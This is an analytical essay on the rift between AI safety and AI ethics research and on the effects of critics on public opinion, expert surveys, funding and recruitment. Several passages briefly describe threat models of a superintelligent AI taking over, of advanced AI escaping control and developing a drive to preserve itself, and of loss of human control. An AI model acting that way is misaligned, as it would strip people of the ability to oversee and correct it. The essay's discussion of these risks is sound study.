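More courtesy would help with the complaints about manners, but the disagreement about probability is harder to resolve. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone could soon build an AI that people cannot control. Someone who thinks this is nearly impossible will wonder why an intelligent person claims to fear it, and may conclude that the person has another motive.

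Yet both sides distrust the companies, worry about competition between them and support many of the same rules. Engineers also complain that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into instructions for building a model. The complaint is fair about some demands, but *Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru, gave companies exact error rates to reduce.

### How far apart the researchers are

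Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the fields of AI safety and AI ethics are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified papers with keywords from only one list as pure safety (45 per cent) or pure ethics (46 per cent), and the rest as mixed (just under 10 per cent). They also classified authors in this way and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

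They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined two authors from the same field. Random pairing would have given about 50 per cent, because the groups of pure safety and pure ethics authors are similar in size. The connections between the fields depended on a small number of people and papers. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of these links, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of same-field collaborations to 90.7 per cent.

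However, the headline figure of 83.1 per cent exaggerates the gap between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' were within their own field. These numbers fit the headline figure only if it excludes every collaboration with a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51 per cent of the network. Some of them may be classed as mixed only because a stray keyword appeared in one paper, but it would still be wrong to conclude that four-fifths of all these researchers' collaborations stay within one field.

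The study also doesn't show whether the public quarrel caused the separation. Researchers who trained in different departments and use different methods seldom write together, even when they get along. The main figures combine all six years, so they don't show whether the gap widened after Torres's essays or the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The sample of conference papers excludes Alignment Forum posts and the books in which ethics scholars make many of their arguments.

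### Present harms as a cause of catastrophe

Some researchers have tried to unite the fields by arguing that present harms can raise existential risk. In 2022 the computer scientists Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen proposed that already documented effects of AI could act as "existential risk factors", which make a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed a similar idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller harms weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock.

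On one view, someone who works on disinformation is also working on existential risk, even if they have never worried about superintelligence. Suppose, for example, that years of fake videos have taught a country's citizens to distrust all news, and that automated systems have put many of them out of work. When an epidemic begins and the government asks people to stay at home, half of them think the epidemic is fake too.

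The idea gives both sides a reason to cooperate, but both can also object to it. A safety researcher can object that many present harms, such as a hiring program that marks down women, are unjust without making civilisation noticeably more fragile. An ethics scholar can object that discrimination would be wrong even if it had no effect on human survival, and may not want to justify work on it by the risk of extinction. The argument therefore works best for disinformation, surveillance and concentrated power, which can weaken the institutions people would need in a crisis.

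AI safety and AI ethics researchers have also cooperated in some practical ways. The computer scientist Stuart Russell helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conferences bring the two fields together. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, covers both biased systems and loss of human control. Its breadth may partly reflect the wishes of governments, since some thirty of them nominated experts to advise on it and they had their own reasons to want a broad survey.

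### Whether criticism changed anything

Safety researchers now spend much of their time testing models that the public already uses, which is closer to what Gebru wanted than speculation about machines in the distant future. But the success of ChatGPT explains this at least as well as her criticism does, because researchers had few such models to test before 2022. That year, Gebru told MIT Technology Review that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good meant working on AGI. 80,000 Hours still decided to concentrate on AGI in 2025, so she evidently did not persuade its leaders.

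Longtermists now rely less on tiny probabilities and astronomical populations when they address the public. Torres may have encouraged this change, but Ord had already made a broader case in 2020, before Torres's best-known essays appeared.

GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism both publish lists of their mistakes. After a 2020 survey found that the effective altruism community was 71 per cent male and 76 per cent white, the centre supported a mentorship programme for women and nonbinary people and helped to organise conferences in more countries. MIT Technology Review judged these efforts limited and noted that the centre had not updated its public page on diversity in two years.

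Larger reforms got serious attention only after FTX collapsed. The forum post *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* urged the movement to bring Cremer into the process and pay her, because the collapse "clearly strengthens the arguments" for accepting the cost of extra safeguards. In 2023 Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism and two colleagues reviewed possible reforms to boards, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing. MacAskill had received proposals on the last two in February 2022, nine months before the collapse, so it was probably the fraud that led people to take reform seriously. Cremer's work still gave reformers a list to start from.

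The biggest step towards her most ambitious proposal, democratic control of grants, was a 2023 vote in which Effective Altruism Forum users decided how to divide a fund of tens of thousands of dollars among charities. Open Philanthropy, which gave away hundreds of millions of dollars that year, continued to choose its own grants.

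## What the public and AI experts think of the field

Three events in November 2022 make it hard to tell how the critics affected the reputation of longtermism and AI safety. FTX went bankrupt on the 11th. On the 30th, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Wired published Gebru's attack on effective altruism, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). If people's opinion of the field rose or fell between 2021 and 2023, any of the three could be responsible.

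### Fraud, criticism and ChatGPT

FTX had been the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026), Bankman-Fried told customers their money was safe while he spent it on property, political donations and investments. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted him in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2026.

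The scandal involved AI safety directly as well as through effective altruism. When FTX failed, Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund, was due to sponsor an AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, with $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. Gebru wrote that she had not seen such a sum in any academic discipline. She also named Bankman-Fried among the billionaires who had funded Anthropic.

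She began her essay with the Bankman-Fried fraud. Journalists were already scrutinising EA because of it, she wrote, but had said less about how EA's donors were steering AI research and setting off a race to build larger models. She could have made most of this argument a year earlier, but readers had much more reason to care about it that month. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology writer Molly White linked the fraud to EA's ideas more directly. She suggested that someone could use EA's reasoning to excuse a massive fraud if they might one day give the proceeds away, and added, "You know, hypothetically." FTX was an example her readers already knew, whether or not Bankman-Fried reasoned that way.

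The three causes should have affected opinion differently. The FTX fraud should have hurt EA's reputation among people who had heard of it, without making anyone less worried about AI. ChatGPT should have made people more worried about AI even if they had never heard of EA. Torres's essays should have hurt longtermism in particular, starting in 2021 and mostly among people who read magazines like *Aeon*. The best way to check would be to interview the same people every year about what they had heard and what they thought. Researchers could also run an experiment, giving some readers a news report on the fraud, others an essay by Torres, and the rest neither.

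Google's related searches are a cruder measure. In early 2022, one of the 19 searches most closely related to "effective altruism" was clearly negative. By the summer of 2023, eight of 19 were, four of them directly about FTX. The other four included "effective altruism cult". Torres also uses the word "cult", but someone who had just read about the FTX fraud might have searched for it too.

### How many people have heard of effective altruism

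Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the EA movement, has surveyed Americans about the movement since before FTX collapsed. It has a stake in the results, but its methods produce very low figures for awareness, which do not make the movement look good.

Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* surveyed 6,130 American adults in April 2022. Respondents picked the terms they had heard of from a long list, so that they wouldn't guess the survey's subject. Those who picked "effective altruism" then explained it in their own words, and researchers graded the explanations. The strict standard required an explanation so specific that someone who had never come across the movement could hardly have written it. Mentioning Peter Singer, for instance, counted in an explanation's favour. A looser standard also accepted vague answers that were probably based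 on real knowledge.

The grading matters because people often claim to know terms they don't, and because they can nearly work out what "effective altruism" means from the words alone. In 2023 the pollster YouGov reported that 22 per cent of Americans were familiar with it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023), Rethink's response, calls this "exceptionally unlikely to be true", since similar numbers claim to know the term and then can't explain it. Even the strict standard probably counts some people who don't know the term. About 10 per cent of the people who met it in 2022 also said they had heard of "gastronomic realism", an obscure philosophical term that fewer than 3 per cent of the whole sample recognised. Rethink suspects that some of them looked up the definition of effective altruism before answering.

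Later figures come from two waves of a larger survey project, described in *Pulse 2024* and Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*. About 5,600 adults took part in the second wave between February and April 2025.

| Survey | Claimed to have heard of EA | Met the looser standard | Met the strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 12% | 2% | under 1% |
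| February to April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% |

The apparent decline may be partly due to a change in the questions. In 2022 everyone who picked the term was asked to explain it, and some who said they didn't know it still guessed its meaning quite well. In 2025 only those who claimed at least a basic understanding were asked. But the figures do rule out a large rise in awareness of EA, despite MacAskill's publicity campaign, the FTX trial and several years of hostile articles.

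Longtermism is even less familiar. In 2025, 5 per cent of people said they had heard of it, while 8 per cent said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which Rethink Priorities had made up. Roughly as many people recognised MacAskill or Bostrom as recognised an invented name. By contrast, 20 per cent said they had heard of Bankman-Fried and 62 per cent of OpenAI.

Most Americans had no opinion of longtermism, so critics such as Torres could do little harm to its reputation among them. But people who know about effective altruism are unusually likely to be well educated and well paid, and they include people the movement hopes to recruit or raise money from. In 2022, nearly 12 per cent of Americans with a graduate degree met the looser standard for awareness of effective altruism, compared with under 4 per cent of those who had only finished high school. Criticism can also be the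 first thing someone hears about the movement. Someone who learned of effective altruism from Sankar's appearance on Fox News in September 2026, when he called it a doomsday cult, had no earlier impression to weigh against his.

### What people think once they know

Most of the few Americans who know about EA like it. In 2025, between 65 and 70 per cent of them had a positive view and between 20 and 28 per cent a negative one, depending on how strictly knowing about EA was defined. A year earlier, 51 per cent of those who met the strict standard had a positive view and 38 per cent a negative one. Rethink found no reliable difference between the two years. Only about 1 per cent of the 5,600 people surveyed met the strict standard, or about 56 people, so a few different answers would change the result considerably.

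The same survey provides the best evidence that the scandal hurt EA's reputation. Among people who met the strict standard, those who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. But people who know about FTX probably follow news about technology and finance, so they are also more likely to have read Gebru's article in Wired. Without a similar comparison for people who have read the critics, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the fraud.

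*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) describes a survey of American students in the months after the collapse. Of the 233 who had heard of EA, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when explaining what the term meant or where they had heard it. These questions are an odd way to measure damage, because a student who first heard of EA from a friend and later turned against it because of the fraud might mention only the friend. One reader suggested asking people whether they had concerns about the movement, and if so, what.

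The same summary includes a claim that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. A national sample would include very few of them, but a change in their views could matter far more than a change in students' views. The fraud also damaged morale within the movement much more than the movement's public standing.

In 2025, Rethink also tested the idea of EA separately from its reputation by showing a short description to people who hadn't heard of it. Of these, 57 per cent responded positively, 36 per cent were neutral and 7 per cent responded negatively. The description presented EA as a careful way of working out how to do the most good, for instance by comparing what charities achieve per dollar, which most people would approve of. It mentioned AI only at the end, as one example of a long-term risk. A description that included Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives might have drawn a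 less positive response, so these figures don't show that the public would side with longtermists against Torres.

The description appealed to 67 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans. Approval had fallen slightly since 2024, with one of the largest drops among Republicans. These results came well over a year before Sankar's essay and the Defense Department's slogan, so neither can explain them. Andreessen and others on the right had been attacking the movement since 2023, but the survey can't show whether they influenced people who said they had never heard of it.

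### Worry about AI

Many people fear AI without having heard of any AI safety researchers. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed.

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 experts with papers from leading machine learning conferences. The survey covered 18 AI risks, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilisation. The voters thought the risks were more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. Over half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, while about 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of experts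 would leave this to technology companies.

The experts' answers are less reliable than the voters', because only 1.5 per cent of the 8,000 researchers Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed took part, even though each was offered $50. Several of the team also worked at organisations concerned with existential risk. Experts and voters both considered existential risks much less likely than economic harm or threats to privacy, but worse if they happened. That fits Price's argument for taking unlikely disasters seriously, but it is also compatible with Gebru's demand for action on present harms, so the results don't simply favour the team's side.

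Safety advocates therefore can't treat public worry about AI as support for their movement. A voter who wants AI slowed down because she expects to lose her job may have no interest in future generations and may dislike Anthropic as much as Torres does. For the same reason, critics who discredit effective altruists won't necessarily make the public less afraid of AI. Events and news coverage probably affect that fear more. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, a few headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capacity for existential harm.

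### What AI researchers think

AI researchers are more likely than the public to have met safety researchers and read their work, so the field had more of a reputation among them for critics to damage. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts to find out what divides them. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers, mostly from a Cambridge fellowship to which Field belonged. People who care about a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the results may overstate researchers' concern.

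Of those who replied, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still think researchers should be concerned about it.

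Only 17 per cent of the researchers Field surveyed agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Respondents from industry disagreed a little more strongly than the safety researchers did, although both groups were small. Few respondents saw safety work the way Sacks and Andreessen portray safety advocates, as an obstacle to the people building AI, though they might view a law that delayed their own models differently.

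The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that the risks are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Bristow and colleagues found a similar disagreement between AI ethics and AI safety, but here it extends across machine learning as a whole.

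Field also asked how well people knew AI safety's basic ideas. A third had never heard of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue what people want, or had only heard of it. For instrumental convergence, the theory that an AI would seek resources whatever its goal, 63 per cent were in the same position. Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence at all, which seems inconsistent with that figure. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their concepts more clearly.

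This may be good advice, but the link between knowing safety concepts and worrying about AI could run in either direction. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to read about it. Learning the terms also need not persuade anyone, just as teaching astronomers the vocabulary of astrology would not make them believe in horoscopes. Unfamiliar terms are common even within machine learning, where more than 40 per cent of Field's respondents knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard topic in university courses. The safety researchers knew less than the others about some of the harder ideas in machine learning, so sceptics have some reason to make the same complaint about them.

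Field's survey is little evidence of the effect of Torres and Gebru's criticism, because none of its nine statements mentioned effective altruism, longtermism or anyone's motives. He took the statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews in 2022, when the interviewer presented the case for existential risk and asked for their response. Their main objections were that AGI was far away or that people could control it. So researchers had technical reasons for doubt before FTX collapsed and before anyone had heard of TESCREAL, and critics of the movement can't have caused much of their scepticism.

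The results may also be out of date. In Field's survey, 35 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Some of them may have changed their minds after the attack on Hugging Face the following year, but their opinion of effective altruists may not have improved.

### How the critics' account reaches journalists

The critics have had far more success with journalists than with the general public. Time profiled Gebru for its list of influential people in the field, calling her "a torchbearer in the world of responsible AI". She was also a guest on the popular podcast The Gray Area, in the episode *Is ethical AI possible?*, and the episode's notes direct listeners to her Wired essay.

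The word TESCREAL spread in the same way. Anjana Ahuja used it in the Financial Times in May 2023. The novelist Charles Stross used it in Scientific American that December to explain why billionaires want to colonise space, and Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar, wrote about it in Prospect the following month. Its meaning has also broadened. Neşe Devenot, who studies psychedelic drugs, has applied it to wealthy people who promote the drugs as psychiatric treatment, a cause that has little to do with AGI.

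Some people mention the word "TESCREAL" in order to reject it. Danyl McLauchlan said on Radio New Zealand that effective altruists mostly want to help the poor and were astounded to be accused of belonging to a eugenic conspiracy. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical", and Torres replied that this was "in the eye of the beholder". Counting how often the word appears in print would therefore overstate how many writers accept the theory behind it.

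The idea of grouping these movements together has spread further than the acronym TESCREAL. In October 2026 a writer for Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, noted that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists were everywhere, both among the people building AI and among those warning about it. The writer called them the "REL nexus" and explained, "This is my coinage since I don't know a better one." Gebru and Torres had introduced their term three years earlier, but the writer, who had spent a fair amount of time learning about these circles, either had not come across it or did not like it.

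The writer may have noticed the overlap without the critics' help, since the people involved have never hidden it. The new label, "REL nexus", also leaves out transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, the parts of the bundle most important to the argument about eugenics. Readers who learn the label will think that a small, close-knit group is on both sides of the AI debate, and may trust its members less, but they won't have heard the claim that the group's ideas descend from Galton's.

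## Effects on funding

Public criticism could affect the money for AI safety in four ways, and each should leave different traces in the records of grants.

- Donors leave: a funder's grants for AI safety shrink soon after an attack, while its grants for other causes continue.
- Donors avoid the label: they pay for the same work through organisations that don't mention effective altruism or longtermism.
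- New donors stay away: the field goes on depending on the few people who already paid for it.
- Rival causes gain: foundations give more to AI ethics groups, whether or not AI safety gets less.

People who never donate because of the criticism are the hardest to detect, since they leave no record. Total funding can also rise even when criticism drives some donors away, because donors who see AI improving quickly have a separate reason to give.

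### The loss of FTX

The FTX fraud removed a large donor within days. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million across all its causes by September. By one estimate, about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August, including $5 million for a research tool called Elicit, $1.5 million for theoretical work at Cornell University, and $250,000 for a survey about when AI would outperform people. In November the fund's staff resigned, warning that it probably could not honour many of its commitments. Many recipients who had been paid after 11 August had to return the money during the bankruptcy.

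Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, gave AI safety about $46 million in 2023. The field had therefore lost a donor that was giving at a similar rate, and the cause was fraud rather than anything Torres or Gebru wrote.

Other grants also seemed to fall. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, at first described a steady decline since the collapse. A reader calculated from its figures that between 2022 and 2024 longtermist grants fell by 13 per cent, global health grants by 9 per cent, grants for building the EA movement by 21 per cent and animal welfare grants by 23 per cent. The larger fall in grants for animal welfare, which the critics did not target, suggests that attacks on longtermism did not cause the decline, since they should have reduced longtermist grants the most. The post was later updated with missing grants that contradicted the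 overall decline, so part of the fall may only reflect incomplete records.

### The growth since 2023

AI safety funding has since grown greatly. The table's totals for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), come from its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The estimates for other funders come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) by Manifund, a website where donors finance projects in public.

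| Funder, in millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about 46 | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 33 | 41 | 35 | 64 |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | under 30 | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | – | – | 30 | up to 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | 0 | 250 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 5–6 | 5–6 | 1.2 | 4 |

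The 2023 figure for Coefficient comes from a different count, so the table probably exaggerates the jump to 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn set up to distribute his money, also supports a few other causes. Even so, the increase since 2024 is far too large to be explained by how the money was counted. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

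Coefficient gives two main reasons for the increase. Many experts now think AI could transform society sooner than they previously expected, and the organisation wants charities to be ready for a wave of new donations. It cites rapid progress in AI, programs that write software by themselves, and the revenue of the leading companies. These are also reasons to expect that funding would have risen regardless of what people wrote about Bostrom.

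New donors have joined too. The funders in Manifund's list add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, counting some money twice because funders sometimes give through one another. Coefficient's share falls from 72 per cent to 54 per cent. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for much of that change, and by November it had still not published a list of its grants in this area. Without the foundation, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62 per cent, still lower than in 2025.

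Some donors began funding AI safety while the attacks were at their worst. On 14 September 2026, the day The Free Press published Sankar's essay and Trump called the danger a hoax, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years. In October Nvidia promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Governments also contribute. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has assembled £27 million for alignment research from a coalition that includes a Canadian government institute, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly funds academic research.

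The Long-Term Future Fund shows the only clear decline in the table. It began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and relied on small donors for about half its income in 2022. It closed in August 2026, and its successor is called the Transformative AI Fund. The departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy, though the closure and new name could also be a sign that longtermism has become an embarrassing label. The fund was also small, with a total budget in a good year equal to about two days of Coefficient's spending in 2026.

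The timing therefore shows that public criticism did not cause AI safety funding to collapse, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. If AI's progress would otherwise have raised the total to $2 billion in 2026 and criticism kept some donors away, the records would look the same as they do now.

### What donors have said

No major donor appears to have publicly named Torres, Gebru or any other outside critic as a reason for withholding money from AI safety. Moskovitz came closest. In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, announced that it would leave a handful of small causes. These made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants, according to *An update from Good Ventures*. Habryka, whose company runs LessWrong, guessed that the couple cared strongly about things that might hurt their public reputation or were "weird" in a way that could cause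 them other problems, and Moskovitz agreed.

Readers took this to mean that he was cutting grants to protect his reputation. He replied that they had overlooked the second half of the guess, which went beyond reputation, and that his example was not about reputation. He had also mentioned his "attack surface", meaning the number of things people could attack him for. When someone asked, he said he meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to argue about where he drew the line. So the critics he complained about were people who wanted him to fund more causes. Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its grants in the areas where it stayed.

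Moskovitz's concerns in 2024 have not kept him away from the rationalists. In 2026 he supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round. He also became one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a grant-making scheme that Habryka announced in July, with about $5 million planned for its first round. Habryka's company runs the venue that hosted the Manifest conference, so a donor trying to avoid guilt by association would have had an obvious reason not to contribute.

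Open Philanthropy's change of name in November 2025 looks at first like a clearer case of avoiding a label. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives different reasons:

- It had begun to work with many donors, while outsiders still thought of it as Moskovitz and Tuna's staff.
- People confused it with better-known organisations.
- "Open" referred partly to an early habit of publishing notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, which it had given up as it grew.

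The post mentions neither effective altruism nor its critics. In a Vox interview, partly reproduced in QOSHE's *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), the chief executive, Alexander Berger, denied that the organisation was trying to fix a problem and said it was carrying out its original plan to advise other rich people. The figures support his account, as Coefficient Giving (2025) reports directing over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that the next year.

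An organisation hoping to attract such donors would have had good reason not to mention a movement they might dislike. Ten months later, Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the effective altruist label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point" and had taken many "reputational hits". He didn't say whether he meant FTX, the critics or both. But the old name hadn't mentioned effective altruism either, so dropping it did little to hide the connection. Berger said in the same interview that Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

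The new donors may be better evidence of the field's reputation than the new name. The two shared funds that Coefficient advertised to them in 2025 were for reducing lead poisoning, with $125 million from a dozen partners, and for economic growth, with $120 million. These donors may have found AI safety disreputable, or they may simply have cared about lead poisoning, which contributes to around a million deaths a year and used to receive at most $15 million a year from philanthropists.

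Reputation has had a more visible effect on who receives grants. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher over public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The company that runs its grant rounds also refuses to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. These decisions concern what grantees themselves say in public, so a funder could make them without being influenced by critics such as Torres.

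### Money for AI ethics

Funding for AI ethics groups grew over the same period, though from a much lower starting point. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.1 million over two years, raising its yearly support from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its support for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose from roughly $115,000 a year under a 2021 grant to about $440,000 a year under an August 2023 grant. The MacArthur Foundation gave DAIR $1 million in 2021 and the Algorithmic Justice League $500,000 in 2023.

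Both August grants came a few months after the letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction, when the distraction argument was at its most popular. The foundations must have started considering them earlier, so the grants are weak evidence that the argument persuaded anyone.

On 1 November 2023, as Britain's AI Safety Summit opened, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects but set no deadline for spending it. In October 2025 a coalition of ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI. The critics' arguments may well have contributed to these pledges, which reflect their view that the public should have more say over AI. But these foundations had never been among the main funders of AI safety, so their money could go to AI ethics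 without reducing AI safety's funding.

Some foundations support both fields. The Packard Foundation, which joined both coalitions, also gave $450,000 over two years to meetings where leading scientists from different countries discuss AI's dangers, according to its grant listing *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

Even if the Humanity AI foundations keep their promise, they will spend an average of $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The critics at DAIR direct readers of their TESCREAL web page to a Politico article about cryptocurrency, worth $665 million at the time, that the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute in 2021. That is more than 200 times the $3.1 million DAIR received from Ford and MacArthur in the grants described above.

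The comparison fairly measures who has money but is misleading about who spends it. Manifund reports that the institute made eight grants in 2025, totaling $7.08 million, although this excludes its own campaigning. The second largest, $1.95 million, went to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which serves both fields.

### Anthropic's new fortunes

KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Torres had feared this flotation. Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and many employees may make large donations.

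None of this money is certain to arrive. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report, notes that the founders can revoke their pledges and that the shares fell below the offer price within a week. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

No one knows how much of the new donors' money would go to AI safety, either. Singer, for example, hopes they will make a great difference to extreme poverty. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) starts with an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading AI companies could create $370 billion in charitable wealth. He then asks how much of it owners can turn into cash, how fast they will give it away and which causes they will choose.

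Under cautious assumptions, the founders' pledge alone would give AI safety $2.8 billion, or $280 million a year for ten years. This assumes that the shares lose half their value, the founders give only half of what they promised, and a tenth of that goes to AI safety. The yearly amount is eight times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, and far more than the Future Fund's grants to AI safety in 2022. Critics would have to drive away a great many ordinary donors to offset this money.

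The field may even struggle to spend the money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice for Coefficient, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that too few people can find and check projects for them. A recruiter has reason to exaggerate the shortage, but if it is real, the field loses less when Torres dissuades a donor than when an experienced grantmaker decides to work elsewhere.

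Criticism could have more influence over who accepts the money. Some funders already try to avoid the conflict of interest that arises when Anthropic's shareholders pay for work that might damage the company. Astralis, which expects to raise about $100 million in 2026, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI businesses, but in October it said that by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it pays people to study.

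## Effects on recruitment and on the effective altruist name

Criticism could keep people out of AI safety, or it could merely stop them calling themselves effective altruists. A graduate who takes a job testing chatbots for dangerous knowledge but never mentions effective altruism has still joined the field. Recruitment to AI safety and identification with effective altruism therefore need separate evidence, and since 2022 they have moved in different directions.

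### Applications to train in AI safety

MATS, one of the main ways into the field, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about ten weeks, mostly in Berkeley. Its first full-scale round had 31 fellows (MATS, *Summer 2022*). The table shows how many people applied to later rounds. The first row comes from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, and the other application counts come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

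| Round | Applications | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 126 offers |

More people apply to MATS in summer than in winter, so the fairest comparison is between summers. Summer applications rose by 23 per cent from 2024 to 2025 and by 52 per cent the year after. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of MATS's directors, gives a faster growth rate of 1.8 times a year. That is about right counting from the winter of 2023–24, but counting from the summer of 2024 gives about 1.4.

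The jump in applications in 2026 is probably smaller than it looks. MATS had shortened its form so that most people could finish it in an hour or two. It had also begun to review applications centrally, and applicants no longer chose mentors until the last stage. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that only 804 got that far. Some applicants had also applied before, so adding the rounds together would count them more than once. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that they were more likely than newcomers to get an offer. None of this explains the growth up to 2025, which came under the old system.

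The number of places has grown much more slowly than the number of applicants. MATS accepted 15 per cent of applicants in the winter of 2023–24 and made offers to under 6 per cent in the summer of 2026. Critics would therefore have to deter a great many people before a place went unfilled. But Rocket and colleagues expect most of the programme's value to come from a few exceptional people, so losing one of them to criticism such as Torres's could matter even though the number of applicants would hardly change.

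The number of people working in the field has grown too. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that it rose from 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 (two half-time workers count as one). Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, and non-technical staff grew from 100 to 500. The author listed the organisations they could find and estimated the staff of each, and a reader pointed out some they had missed. Better counting could explain part of the increase, but probably not most of it. Rocket and colleagues put the number of technical researchers at about 500, which is between the post's technical estimates for 2022 and 2025.

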